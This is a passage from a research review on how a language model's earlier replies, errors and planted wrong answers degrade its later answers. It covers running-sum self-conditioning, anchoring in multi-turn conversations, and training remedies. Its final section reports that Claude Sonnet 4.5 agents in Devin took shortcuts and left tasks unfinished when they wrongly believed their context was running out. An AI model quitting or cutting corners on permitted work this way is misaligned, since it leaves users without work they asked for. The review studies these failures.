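Larger models lost less accuracy with a healed history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, all run without thinking) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But all three got worse as the share of errors in the history rose, and the researchers concluded that self-conditioning increases with model size.

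The length effect in this experiment is weaker evidence for context pressure than its name suggests. At turn 100, a healed history contains 98 correct but outdated totals, and part of the accuracy loss could come from the model confusing one of them with the latest total. The larger sums may also lower accuracy. And a hundred one-word turns probably come to only a few thousand tokens, so near-perfect accuracy at that length is little evidence of how an agent would perform with 100,000 tokens in its context. These objections don't affect the self-conditioning result much, because both versions of the history have the same length and the same number of old totals.

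Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is in-context learning applied to the model's own mistakes. In-context learning lets a model use worked examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at it, so they would also be better at following bad examples. The researchers inferred this from the models' behaviour without examining their internals.

A problem the researchers ran into supports the explanation. They asked some models to reason step by step but removed the reasoning from earlier turns to save space. After a few turns, the models stopped reasoning and gave only answers, matching their edited history, although the instruction was still there. No error was involved, so this is priming by a repeated pattern in the history.

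### Shortening the history, checking and voting

The researchers also tried to prevent the decline by keeping only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. This works because the model needs only the latest total from its past. But like a restart, it both shortens the context and removes earlier errors, so we can't tell from this which explanation is right.

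Asking the model to check its previous total each turn, and recalculate the sum if necessary before going on, was less successful. This helped the Gemma3 models early on, when they were reasoning step by step. But the checks used many tokens, so the context window filled up sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and some of their checks contained new arithmetic errors. Taking a majority vote among several replies also helped only a little.

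### A ledger that separates the errors

A single score per turn can hide that only some parts of a job get worse. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored each part separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, kept a ledger for 400 steps. Each record had a four-character code, two numbers and a random token. The model had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies, including any errors, stayed in the history.

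Serval ran this 20 times on each of two machines. For each kind of error, he measured the rate per step among runs that had not yet made that error. On the first machine, the rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.0019 before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps, and the rate for processing the current record stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049.

Part of the rise came from harder questions, because a code can only return after 150 or 300 steps once the run has lasted that long. For codes that returned after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on. However, it began to report new codes as old ones. On the first machine, this happened once before step 200 and 39 times after. Interference could explain this, since the model has a growing number of similar codes to confuse.

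Serval then checked whether self-conditioning could be responsible by counting only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run. The rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. He decided on this check after seeing the data, and there were only ten late errors. Still, the result suggests that a model can get worse without any earlier mistakes to copy.

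In another test, Serval planted a single error by adding 10 to the count in the model's latest reply at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, every later count would be correct, because each adds one to the previous count. So an agent can carry an old error forward for a long time without becoming more likely to make new ones. A developer who looks only at the results would find it hard to tell this apart from self-conditioning.

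When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each new record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, while the model processed the current record about as well as before. He removed the text from the history after each step, so it did not pile up. At step 100, it made the prompt only about 14% longer (around 6,670 tokens instead of 5,860). The plain runs must have gone far beyond that length by step 400, and their counters made no errors, so total prompt length can't explain the failure.

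Inserting useful text caused the same problem. A list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors to about a quarter on one machine, but it broke the counter in all 20 runs. Serval considers it possible that any inserted block disturbs the regular pattern of records and replies that the model has been continuing, but could not confirm this. Many harnesses insert memories or reminders before a message, so this explanation would be worth testing on agents.

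Reminders of the exact count before every message prevented counter failures. In 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Neutral text of the same length didn't help (19 failures). With a single reminder after the first error, the count stayed correct to the end in only 4 of 15 runs. The program supplying the reminders always had the correct count, which an agent's harness often won't have.

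### Why thinking might remove self-conditioning

In Sinha and colleagues' most encouraging result, the thinking versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before they answer, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons. First, developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same style. Second, the history doesn't include the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may think about each turn independently.

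We can't tell from the experiment which reason matters, because the Qwen3 thinking models had both the training and the shortened history. Step-by-step reasoning alone did not prevent self-conditioning, which still occurred in Gemma3 models that were prompted to reason and had artificial reasoning traces kept in their history. A useful next test would be to leave a thinking model's old reasoning in the context and see whether the effect returns.

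The researchers noticed that the Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their traces. The models presumably recalculated the whole sum from the words, which were all still in the context. If so, wrong totals in the history would do no harm. Recalculation would also complicate the scoring, since the true total isn't a correct update of a wrong one. Models without thinking don't have the option of recalculating, as neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi-K2 could reliably add up more than six words in one turn when they had to answer directly.

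*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) supports the idea that the benefit comes from fresh reasoning about the current state. The experiment kept agents' histories fixed and varied the text just before the next command. When that text was the model's own reasoning, the share of attempts that broke a rule fell from 49% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Filler of the same length did not have this effect. An accurate table of the current state reduced the shares only to 32% and 16%, so the models seem to benefit from working out the state themselves.

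### Thinking agents still see their old work

Self-conditioning may still affect agents, even though most now run on thinking models. A harness that drops old reasoning still leaves the agent's code, commands and explanations in its context, and Codex, as Bolin described it, sends the reasoning back as well. An agent also has to build on its earlier work, because it can't redo its whole project at every step the way Qwen3 could recalculate a sum.

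Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that errors in earlier work can mislead a reasoning model. They gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked the models to check these drafts, then write a new solution. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models on ten problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

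| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

The Qwen3 models did much worse after wrong drafts, although thinking models from the same family had ignored wrong totals. This is probably because a draft, unlike a total, contains a whole approach to the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. Solutions written after a wrong draft resembled that draft more than solutions written without one did. On most tasks, accuracy also fell when the prompt said explicitly that the draft was wrong.

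The drafts made the prompt longer, and the main comparison had no filler of the same length. But correct drafts generally improved performance, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The stronger models were much more robust. GPT-5 lost about six points on two other competitions and nothing on a third. The drafts came from a few of the open models and appeared in the prompt, so most of the models were reading mistakes they hadn't made. An agent's failed attempts at a bug are more like these drafts than like wrong totals, which is a reason not to assume that thinking makes agents immune. These results don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 suffer noticeably.

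Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in real agent runs. They read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that it resembled about 48% of those in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require tools). In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are only suggestive, since an agent may repeat a search because it is copying itself or because it has no better idea. Distinguishing the two would require correcting the errors in the history and running the agent again.

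### Healing a history when the error is real

Healing is harder with an agent, because its mistakes change files and databases as well as the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this with two recent models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5. In their main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. They stopped the task at 319 points after an agent had entered a wrong value. At each point, they edited the history, let one of the two models take over, and measured how many of the next few squares (usually three) ended up correct.

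With the original history, the models got 50% of these squares right. Accuracy fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid. It rose to 66% when they left the error visible and added a note that identified it and gave the right value, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. If copying from the history were all that mattered, the models should have done better with the rewritten history than with the original, because the rewrite replaced the wrong value with the right one.

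One likely cause of the fall is that the model had no reason to return to a square the history marked as done. But most of the loss was on the other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The histories also came from other models and the edit involved only one error, so the experiment doesn't measure self-conditioning. But it shows a limit of the healed-history method. In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the text, so correcting the text corrects everything. With a real agent, the experimenter also has to correct the files or the database, or the healed history will be false.

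## Earlier answers that pull later ones toward them

Few people ask a model to keep a running total for a hundred turns, but models also tend to stick to earlier answers, right or wrong, when they answer ordinary questions and write code. This happens in conversations that fill only a tiny part of the context window.

### Wrong answers planted in short conversations

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested two ways of introducing wrong answers. In some runs, the conversation already contained two rounds of the question followed by a wrong reply from the assistant, and the user then asked the question again without comment. In others, there was no earlier conversation, and the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question. The wrong answer was usually the model's own most frequent mistake on that problem. The table shows accuracy on 43 problems about geometric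 shapes, with 50 attempts per problem.

| Model | Question alone | After two wrong replies | With a wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The paper's headline figure for these problems, a 38% drop, is relative to the original accuracy. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 37% after the wrong replies and by 39% after the user's suggestion, or about 20 and 22 percentage points. The drop also varied widely between models. After the wrong replies, GPT-4.1 lost 29 points and Sonnet 4.6 lost only 5.

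Two copies of a short question and a number probably add a few hundred tokens at most, so context pressure is not a plausible cause. The models may have copied the format of the planted replies as well as the wrong number. Those replies gave an answer with no working, and a model that imitates them will reason less, as some of Sinha and colleagues' models did when their earlier reasoning was missing from the history. Copying the format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 lost almost as much when the mistake came from the user and there was no earlier reply to imitate.

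For programming, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try. Success fell by 36% on average after five wrong solutions from the assistant and by 45% after a wrong solution from the user. The paper's other headline figure, 40%, comes from these two results. Nam and colleagues don't specify whether the drops are relative, but they probably are, because a model that fails most of these problems doesn't have 45 percentage points to lose. The models were already weak on these problems, so we can't assume a similar loss on code that a model normally gets right.

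In a test of repeated mistakes, three small open models (2 to 4 billion parameters) answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.1% with a clean history, 58.8% after one wrong reply and 49.3% after five. Its loss grew from 10% to 24% of its original accuracy, which is the smallest increase among the three models and apparently the source of the "additional 14+%" in the paper's abstract. Between one mistake and five, the models' accuracy fell by a further 8 to 11 percentage points. The abstract gives the 14+% figure soon after the results for the large commercial models, but it comes only from the small ones.

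The models' choice of wrong answers is the strongest evidence that they were copying. The science questions in GPQA-Diamond have four options each, so if a longer prompt only made the questions harder, accuracy should fall no lower than about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. After five wrong replies, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 15.2%. In a wider test of seven small models on the same questions, at least 75% of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one after ten repetitions, compared with the third expected by chance. The planted options were random, so they weren't mistakes that the models were already inclined to make.

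The effect depends on the questions too. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, five wrong replies lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy only from 65.7% to 63.6%.

### Copying an answer that was correct

Even a correct earlier answer can narrow what a model does next. For each of five programming problems, Nam and colleagues wrote a correct solution that differed from the model's usual one. In one problem, the task is to decide whether a single swap can put three cards in order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally solved it by counting misplaced letters, while the planted solution listed all six possible orders with their answers.

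When the planted solution appeared five times in its history, Claude copied that solution's approach in 213 of 250 attempts across the five problems. It had never used that approach without the example. On three of the problems, all 50 attempts were exactly the same, whereas Claude had previously written 13, 3 and 27 different versions. GPT-4.1 adopted the planted approach almost exclusively on one problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its approach.

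The paper reports average adoption rates of 20% for solutions in the assistant's replies and 28% for those suggested by the user. These appear to be average counts out of 50 attempts, mislabeled as percentages. The paper's table implies rates of 41% and 55%, about twice those reported in the text.

In an agent session, this would mean that a clumsy design chosen in the first ten minutes could persist simply because it is already in the context. No test would fail, and correcting the errors in the history would not help.

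### Real conversations without the model's replies

Users seldom ask the same question three times in a row without comment. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B) wrote new replies to the users' later messages, once with the full history and once with each of these reduced versions:

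- every user message, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
- only the latest exchange
- every user message, with a placeholder instead of each reply
- no history at all

GPT-5 then judged which of two replies was better. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgements and agreed with 74 on quality.

Summaries often did better than the full history, and the latest exchange alone was often enough. Both used only about an eighth of the context. Removing all the replies reduced quality modestly, while removing the whole history reduced it a lot. So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that made sense on their own.

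In this comparison, the models read replies that other, mostly older models had written. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did about as well or slightly better without them. Qwen3-4B still gave better answers on average with them, as did GPT-5.2, the most capable of the four.

In some cases, earlier replies still caused what the team calls "context pollution", where errors, invented facts or habits of style carry over into a later reply. In one example, Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, then repeated both titles in an abstract for a different text that mentioned neither. In another, a user asked the model to reflect on its tutorial about Python functions, and it wrote the tutorial again.

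To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 of GPT-5.2's replies, each with the conversation up to that point, and decide whether an earlier reply had harmed it. They instructed Haiku to ignore normal continuity and flag only clear harm. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 of the 150 conversations. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction.

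The researchers checked some of the flagged replies by hand, which can catch false alarms but not missed cases. Haiku also had to guess at a cause, which is a more basic problem. If GPT-5.2 repeats a false claim about a novel, it may be copying its earlier reply, or it might have made the claim anyway. Haiku had no way to compare the reply with what GPT-5.2 would have written given a different history.

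Huang and colleagues therefore took 96 of the flagged cases, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku found no pollution in any of the new answers. This fits priming better than context pressure, because the length had not changed, but the result was almost guaranteed. With the earlier replies gone, Haiku had nothing to match a repeated error against, so it would not have counted the error as carried over. Scoring the new answers for correctness would have been a better test, as would rerunning the original histories to see how often the same faults came back.

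### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which Crosley cites, is the best-known study of models in conversation. It split tasks that normally fit in one prompt into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with a single complete prompt. A February 2026 update reported a 33% drop for newer models.

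In an invented example, a user asks what it will cost to paint a room, and the model assumes a ceiling height and a price per litre and gives a total. Over the next few messages, the user mentions the size of the room, that it needs two coats, that the ceiling is unusually high, and what the paint costs. By the last message the model has all the information it needs, but its history also contains several totals based on assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

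The conversations behind the 39% drop had only about eight turns, so the result is poor evidence that models get worse as their context fills up, though people often quote it that way. One of the six tasks involves summarising long documents, but those documents are just as long when they arrive in a single prompt. The main differences between the conversations and the single prompts are when the information arrives and what the model has already written by then.

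### Early guesses or an unclear request

Laban and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to models making assumptions too early and then relying on them. Another possible explanation is that a task cut into pieces is harder to understand, whatever the model wrote earlier. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two by also testing the same pieces, in the same order, in a single message. If the wording or order of the pieces were the problem, the model should do just as badly with the single message as when the pieces arrive over several turns. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores.

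| Task | One complete prompt | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 87.4 | 65.9 |
| Code, function calls and database queries | 85.4 | 78.8 | 48.8 |
| Table descriptions and summaries | 28.4 | 24.8 | 19.4 |

On its own, cutting up the request accounts for only 2.8 of the 24.3 points lost in mathematics. It accounts for a larger share of the loss in the other tasks, about 18% in code and similar work and 40% in writing. So an unclear request is part of the problem, particularly in writing, but most of the loss appears only when the model has to reply before it has all the information.

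That still doesn't prove that the replies cause the loss, since the multi-turn version also spreads the information across turns. A more direct test keeps the turns and removes the model's replies. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft ran such a test in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), using tasks from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. On 107 database tasks, gpt-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full history and 69.2% without its own replies. Huang and colleagues also found that removing replies recovered part of the loss in mathematics.

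We can test the other half of the explanation by giving the model a clear request and adding only the bad reply. When Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B complete mathematics problems with a wrong solution in an earlier assistant turn, its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. When the user suggested a wrong answer as a hint instead, accuracy fell to 63.1%. The two additions had different formats, so this doesn't show that the model is more influenced by its own answers than by the user's. A finished wrong solution is probably more misleading than a tentative guess, so we shouldn't expect every early guess to lower accuracy this much.

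These results suggest that most of the loss comes from anchoring rather than from the unclear request. The two are connected, because a model that is missing information guesses, and the guess stays in the history after the information arrives.

Stronger models have this problem too. On tasks selected because GPT-5.2 had failed them, removing the models' earlier replies raised GPT-5.4's average from 60.4% to 74.5% and Kimi K2.6's from 60.4% to 68.2%. Selecting tasks this way makes the problem look bigger than it would be on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't explain why each model did better on the same tasks without its earlier replies.

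### Most earlier text is harmless

The researchers at San Diego and Microsoft also tested which parts of a model's replies hurt accuracy. They took 111 passages from 30 conversations and reran the final turn many times with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But removing any one of 16 passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, when chance would have produced about 9 such passages. A few passages therefore mattered a lot, and most did not matter at all. If length were responsible, we would expect removing any passage of a given size to help by a similar amount.

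A second result suggests that models have trouble avoiding this kind of influence even when they are warned about it. The team built a tool that works out what the user wants, checks the assistant's earlier replies against that, and can restart the conversation from the result. In the version that worked, the step that writes down the user's requirements is given only the user's messages. When it was also given the assistant's replies, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics, from 53% to 11% in programming and from 32% to 8% on database tasks. Instructing that step to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap.

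These are single runs on roughly 20 difficult problems per task, so the exact figures could easily change. Without any tool, the model scored 60%, 16% and 4%. In mathematics and programming, using a reviewer that had read the flawed replies was worse than using no reviewer. Developers who ask a second model to check an agent's work usually show it the whole transcript, and this result is a reason to reconsider doing so.

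### When following the history is right

A model's tendency to build on its earlier answers can also be useful. When people ask it to shorten the second paragraph or add a column to the table it has just made, it has to work from what it wrote. Users sometimes even want the narrowing that Nam and colleagues measured, since a developer who has accepted one solution may not want a different one each time.

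Their experiment with opinions is particularly hard to interpret. The team asked models to answer yes or no to 56 contested claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. When the history contained two earlier replies that contradicted its usual view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the unusual answer in 40% of attempts, up from 4%. When the user stated the opposing view instead, the figure was 25%. Nam and colleagues treat this as a failure, and a model that changes its opinion because of two earlier replies is indeed easily influenced. But if the model had really said "no" twice, a user would probably find a third "no" less strange than a sudden "yes".

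Agents often need the history. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a test on tau2-bench in which an agent handles support calls for a telephone company and uses tools to diagnose the fault. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 solved 68 to 79% of the cases with the full history, but none when the assistant's turns were removed. Those turns contained the results of the diagnostic checks, so without them the agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

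The team's selective tool avoided this collapse but did not beat the full history. Its most cautious version solved 58 to 72% of the cases, and the difference between its results and those with the full history could be due to chance. So removing replies helps most when the user's messages contain the whole task, and it stops helping when the replies contain something the model needs. An agent's history usually contains both its bad guesses and the facts it has discovered, sometimes in the same message.

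### Training against bad histories

Instead of removing earlier replies, which may be too crude, developers could train models to follow them only when they are correct. Nam and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on their three small models. They put wrong answers in the conversation during training and rewarded the model only when it resisted them.

On average, this raised accuracy over ordinary reinforcement learning by a relative 43% when the history contained wrong replies, and by a relative 60% when the user suggested a wrong answer. The gains varied a lot. After three wrong replies, Gemma-2-2B scored 69.5% on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, compared with 29% after ordinary training. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the logical tasks.

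The remedy was much less useful when models had to recover from their own mistakes. In a test with three consecutive attempts at the same question, it improved Gemma's results on science questions, but most of the other gains over ordinary training were around a point or less. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model in this situation may be copying its mistake and may also be unable to solve the question. Training it to ignore bad answers helps only with the copying.

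Lin and colleagues used a method aimed at models that can solve the task but lose their way in conversation. It compares two copies of the same model. One copy, which stays fixed, reads the complete prompt. The other, which is being trained, reads the split conversation, including its own early replies, and writes the final answer. At each token of that answer, both copies give probabilities for what should come next, and training brings the second copy's probabilities closer to the first's. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the quantity to minimise is

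$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the copy being trained, $\pi_0$ the fixed copy, $h$ the split conversation, $c$ the complete prompt and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical.

After Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics conversations alone, its score on split mathematics problems rose from 65.9 to 82.5, while its score on complete prompts stayed at 90.2. Its average on the other kinds of task rose from 36.9 to 49.8. The planted wrong solution had cut the model's accuracy to 33.0% before this training; afterward, the model scored 89.3% with the same solution planted.

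These gains also suggest that Qwen3-8B could solve most of these problems before the training and that its earlier replies were hindering it. The fixed copy has no knowledge that the trained copy lacks, so the training can't have worked by teaching better mathematics. A larger model in the fixed role was less effective, raising the mathematics score only to 69.9.

Lin and colleagues tested the method only on open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B gained just 1.7 points on split mathematics problems, compared with about 16 on the other tasks. In a narrow check, the trained Qwen3-8B could still use information from an earlier assistant turn when it needed to. They did not test the method on long agent runs like the support calls, where a model trained to rely less on its own replies might also ignore its test results.

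## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the belief that space is running out

A session's history can also show how much room is left in the context window. With at least one model, this information seems to have made agents stop work too early.

### Hurrying with room to spare

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin, its coding agent, around Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes Sonnet 4.5 as the first model the team had seen that kept track of its own context window. As a session approached the limit, the model began to summarise its progress unprompted and settled on fixes more quickly. This is sensible when space is short, but the model also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room.

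Cognition called this "context anxiety". The phrase is a label for behaviour, and nothing in the case depends on whether the model feels anything.

Forceful instructions not to wrap up early helped only partly, and the team had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The model also ran many tool calls in parallel early in a session and became more cautious near the limit, which looks like pacing.

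According to *Understanding the context window*, Anthropic's documentation from the time of Sonnet 4.5, the API (the service through which a harness calls the model) wrote the size of the window into the context at the start. After each tool call, it added a line with the tokens used so far and the tokens remaining. Anthropic says it trained the model to use these figures to keep working until the end, but in Devin they sometimes led it to stop early.

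The counter doesn't explain why Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures. Interference from old counter lines can't easily explain this either, because earlier lines show more space remaining, and using one by mistake would make the model overestimate. Perhaps Devin ran its tools in a way that didn't trigger the updates, and the model had only the starting total to work from.

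### A larger limit that Devin never reached

Cognition worked around the problem by switching on Sonnet 4.5's optional window of 1 million tokens, which was then in beta, while still capping actual use at 200,000 tokens, the size of the standard window. Cognition says the model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts or the drop in performance.

The table shows what the counter would have displayed, following the format in Anthropic's documentation.

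| Tokens used | Shown as remaining, standard window | Shown as remaining, 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 950,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 850,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 |

In an ordinary session, the tokens used and the tokens remaining change together because they add up to the limit. A developer who sees an agent get sloppy at 150,000 tokens can't tell which is responsible. Cognition's workaround separated the two by letting Devin use as much text as before while the count of remaining tokens shown to the model never fell below 800,000.

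The workaround would also make errors in the model's own estimate harmless. Suppose it has used 120,000 tokens but estimates 180,000. With the standard window, it would estimate that 20,000 tokens remained instead of 80,000, and might well start to wrap up. With the larger window, it would estimate 820,000 instead of 880,000, which makes no practical difference.

### What the report lacks

Cognition did not report how many sessions ended early before or after the change, or how the team decided that a task was incomplete. It also did not describe assigning sessions at random to the two settings, so the sessions may have differed in other ways, such as task difficulty or prompt instructions. Anthropic may also have served long-context requests differently in some respect other than the counter.

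The report contains little about the other effects of a long context. "Behaves normally" seems to mean that the model stopped hurrying. It might still have been worse at finding or combining facts at 190,000 tokens than at 20,000, but nobody reported testing this.

Anthropic also reports the behaviour, though not the workaround. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, it says that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early in Anthropic's own harness too. Compaction alone didn't solve the problem, so the engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent. In its prompting guide, Anthropic also warns that Claude may try to finish as it approaches the limit, and suggests telling it that the harness will compact the context so that it doesn't stop early. Anthropic made the model and had no obvious reason to invent this fault, but it gives no counts either. Press coverage adds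 no evidence. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, retold Cognition's account for *Fortune* without an independent test.

Developers can no longer repeat the workaround exactly through Anthropic's API. The current version of Anthropic's *Context windows* lists only a 200,000-token window for Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has deprecated the model on its own platforms.

### Whether later Claude models still do it

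Anthropic's accounts differ on how completely the behaviour disappeared in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. The engineering post says the model "largely removed" it, so the engineers could drop the resets and run one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* and *Agent Harness Design* (2026) make the same comparison but say the behaviour "was gone". All three probably describe the same experience at Anthropic, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

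Opus 4.5 may also have lacked the cue. Anthropic's current *Context windows* page lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as receiving the automatic counter. In June 2026 the page still listed Sonnet 4.6 too, but neither version lists Opus 4.5. Unless Anthropic's harness supplied its own counter, the move from Sonnet to Opus changed both the model and the information it received, so better training or the missing counter could explain the improvement.

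Most of the available evidence on the models of 2026 is promotional. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research says Claude Fable 5 worked for eight hours overnight and made real progress, while earlier agents could stay on task for a couple of minutes, maybe an hour. But Cognition's earlier report on Sonnet 4.5 described multi-hour sessions as dramatically faster and more reliable. The customer story doesn't mention context anxiety, and an agent that can work for eight hours may still hurry in some sessions.

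### Worrying about the length of an answer

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, was the first systematic study of the phenomenon, though it measured something slightly different. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 need 4,095. The models had to write out every move.

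The team used 30 problems at each of nine sizes and had 1,585 attempts to analyze. LLM judges searched each model's reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write. If a failed attempt contained such a remark and the model gave up, the researchers counted the failure as "anxiety-driven". These made up 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% for DeepSeek R1, 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The term "context anxiety" was coined to describe Sonnet 4.5, but by this measure it was among the least affected models.

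After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, attempts with signs of worry were 15 percentage points less accurate. Correct answers with such signs were also about 2,300 tokens longer, or 54%. (In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, worry also went with lower accuracy, but there the correct answers were shorter.)

Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the problem to bad estimates. When they asked the models how many tokens their answers had taken, the estimates were about 24% too high for attempts with signs of worry and 19% too low for the others. But the models made these estimates after they had finished, so the estimates can't have caused them to give up. A model might misjudge length and then stop, or difficulty with the puzzle might cause both the worried remark and the wrong answer.

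Some of the worry was also justified. The paper says every problem fitted within the models' output limits, but by its own figures this was false for Claude. At about 25 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 102,000 tokens, and the Claude models had a limit of 64,000, so a Claude model that called this answer too long was right. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking needed about 53,000 of their 60,000 tokens, which left little room for reasoning if reasoning counted towards the limit. The accuracy table also lists Sonnet 4.5 as solving 2% of the 12-disk problems. That should have been impossible under the limit, and 30 problems can't produce a score of 2%, since a single success would be 3%.

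The judges were not very reliable either. On average, two LLM judges agreed on 78% of attempts. In a sample of 50, the panel missed 20% of the cases that human readers identified and wrongly flagged 21% of the others. The human readers agreed only moderately with each other.

The researchers manipulated only the training data. They fine-tuned another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions to problems with even numbers of disks, using only solutions whose reasoning showed no worry, and tested it on odd numbers. A control model had the same amount of training on correct solutions that were not filtered for worry.

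| Disks | Attempts with worry, before → after | Solved before training | Solved after filtered training | Solved after unfiltered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The large gap between the two kinds of training at five disks suggests that the filter mattered, although it may also have selected reasoning that was better in other ways. At seven disks, however, the share of attempts with worry fell by almost half, but the model solved only about one more problem in 30. Most of the seven-disk failures probably had another cause, and the worry may only have accompanied them.

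None of these puzzles involved a long session, and the worry was about the length of a future answer rather than a context that had filled up. So the paper supports the general idea that a model may give up because a task looks too long, but it doesn't test what Cognition saw in Devin.

### Budgets that help and budgets that hurt

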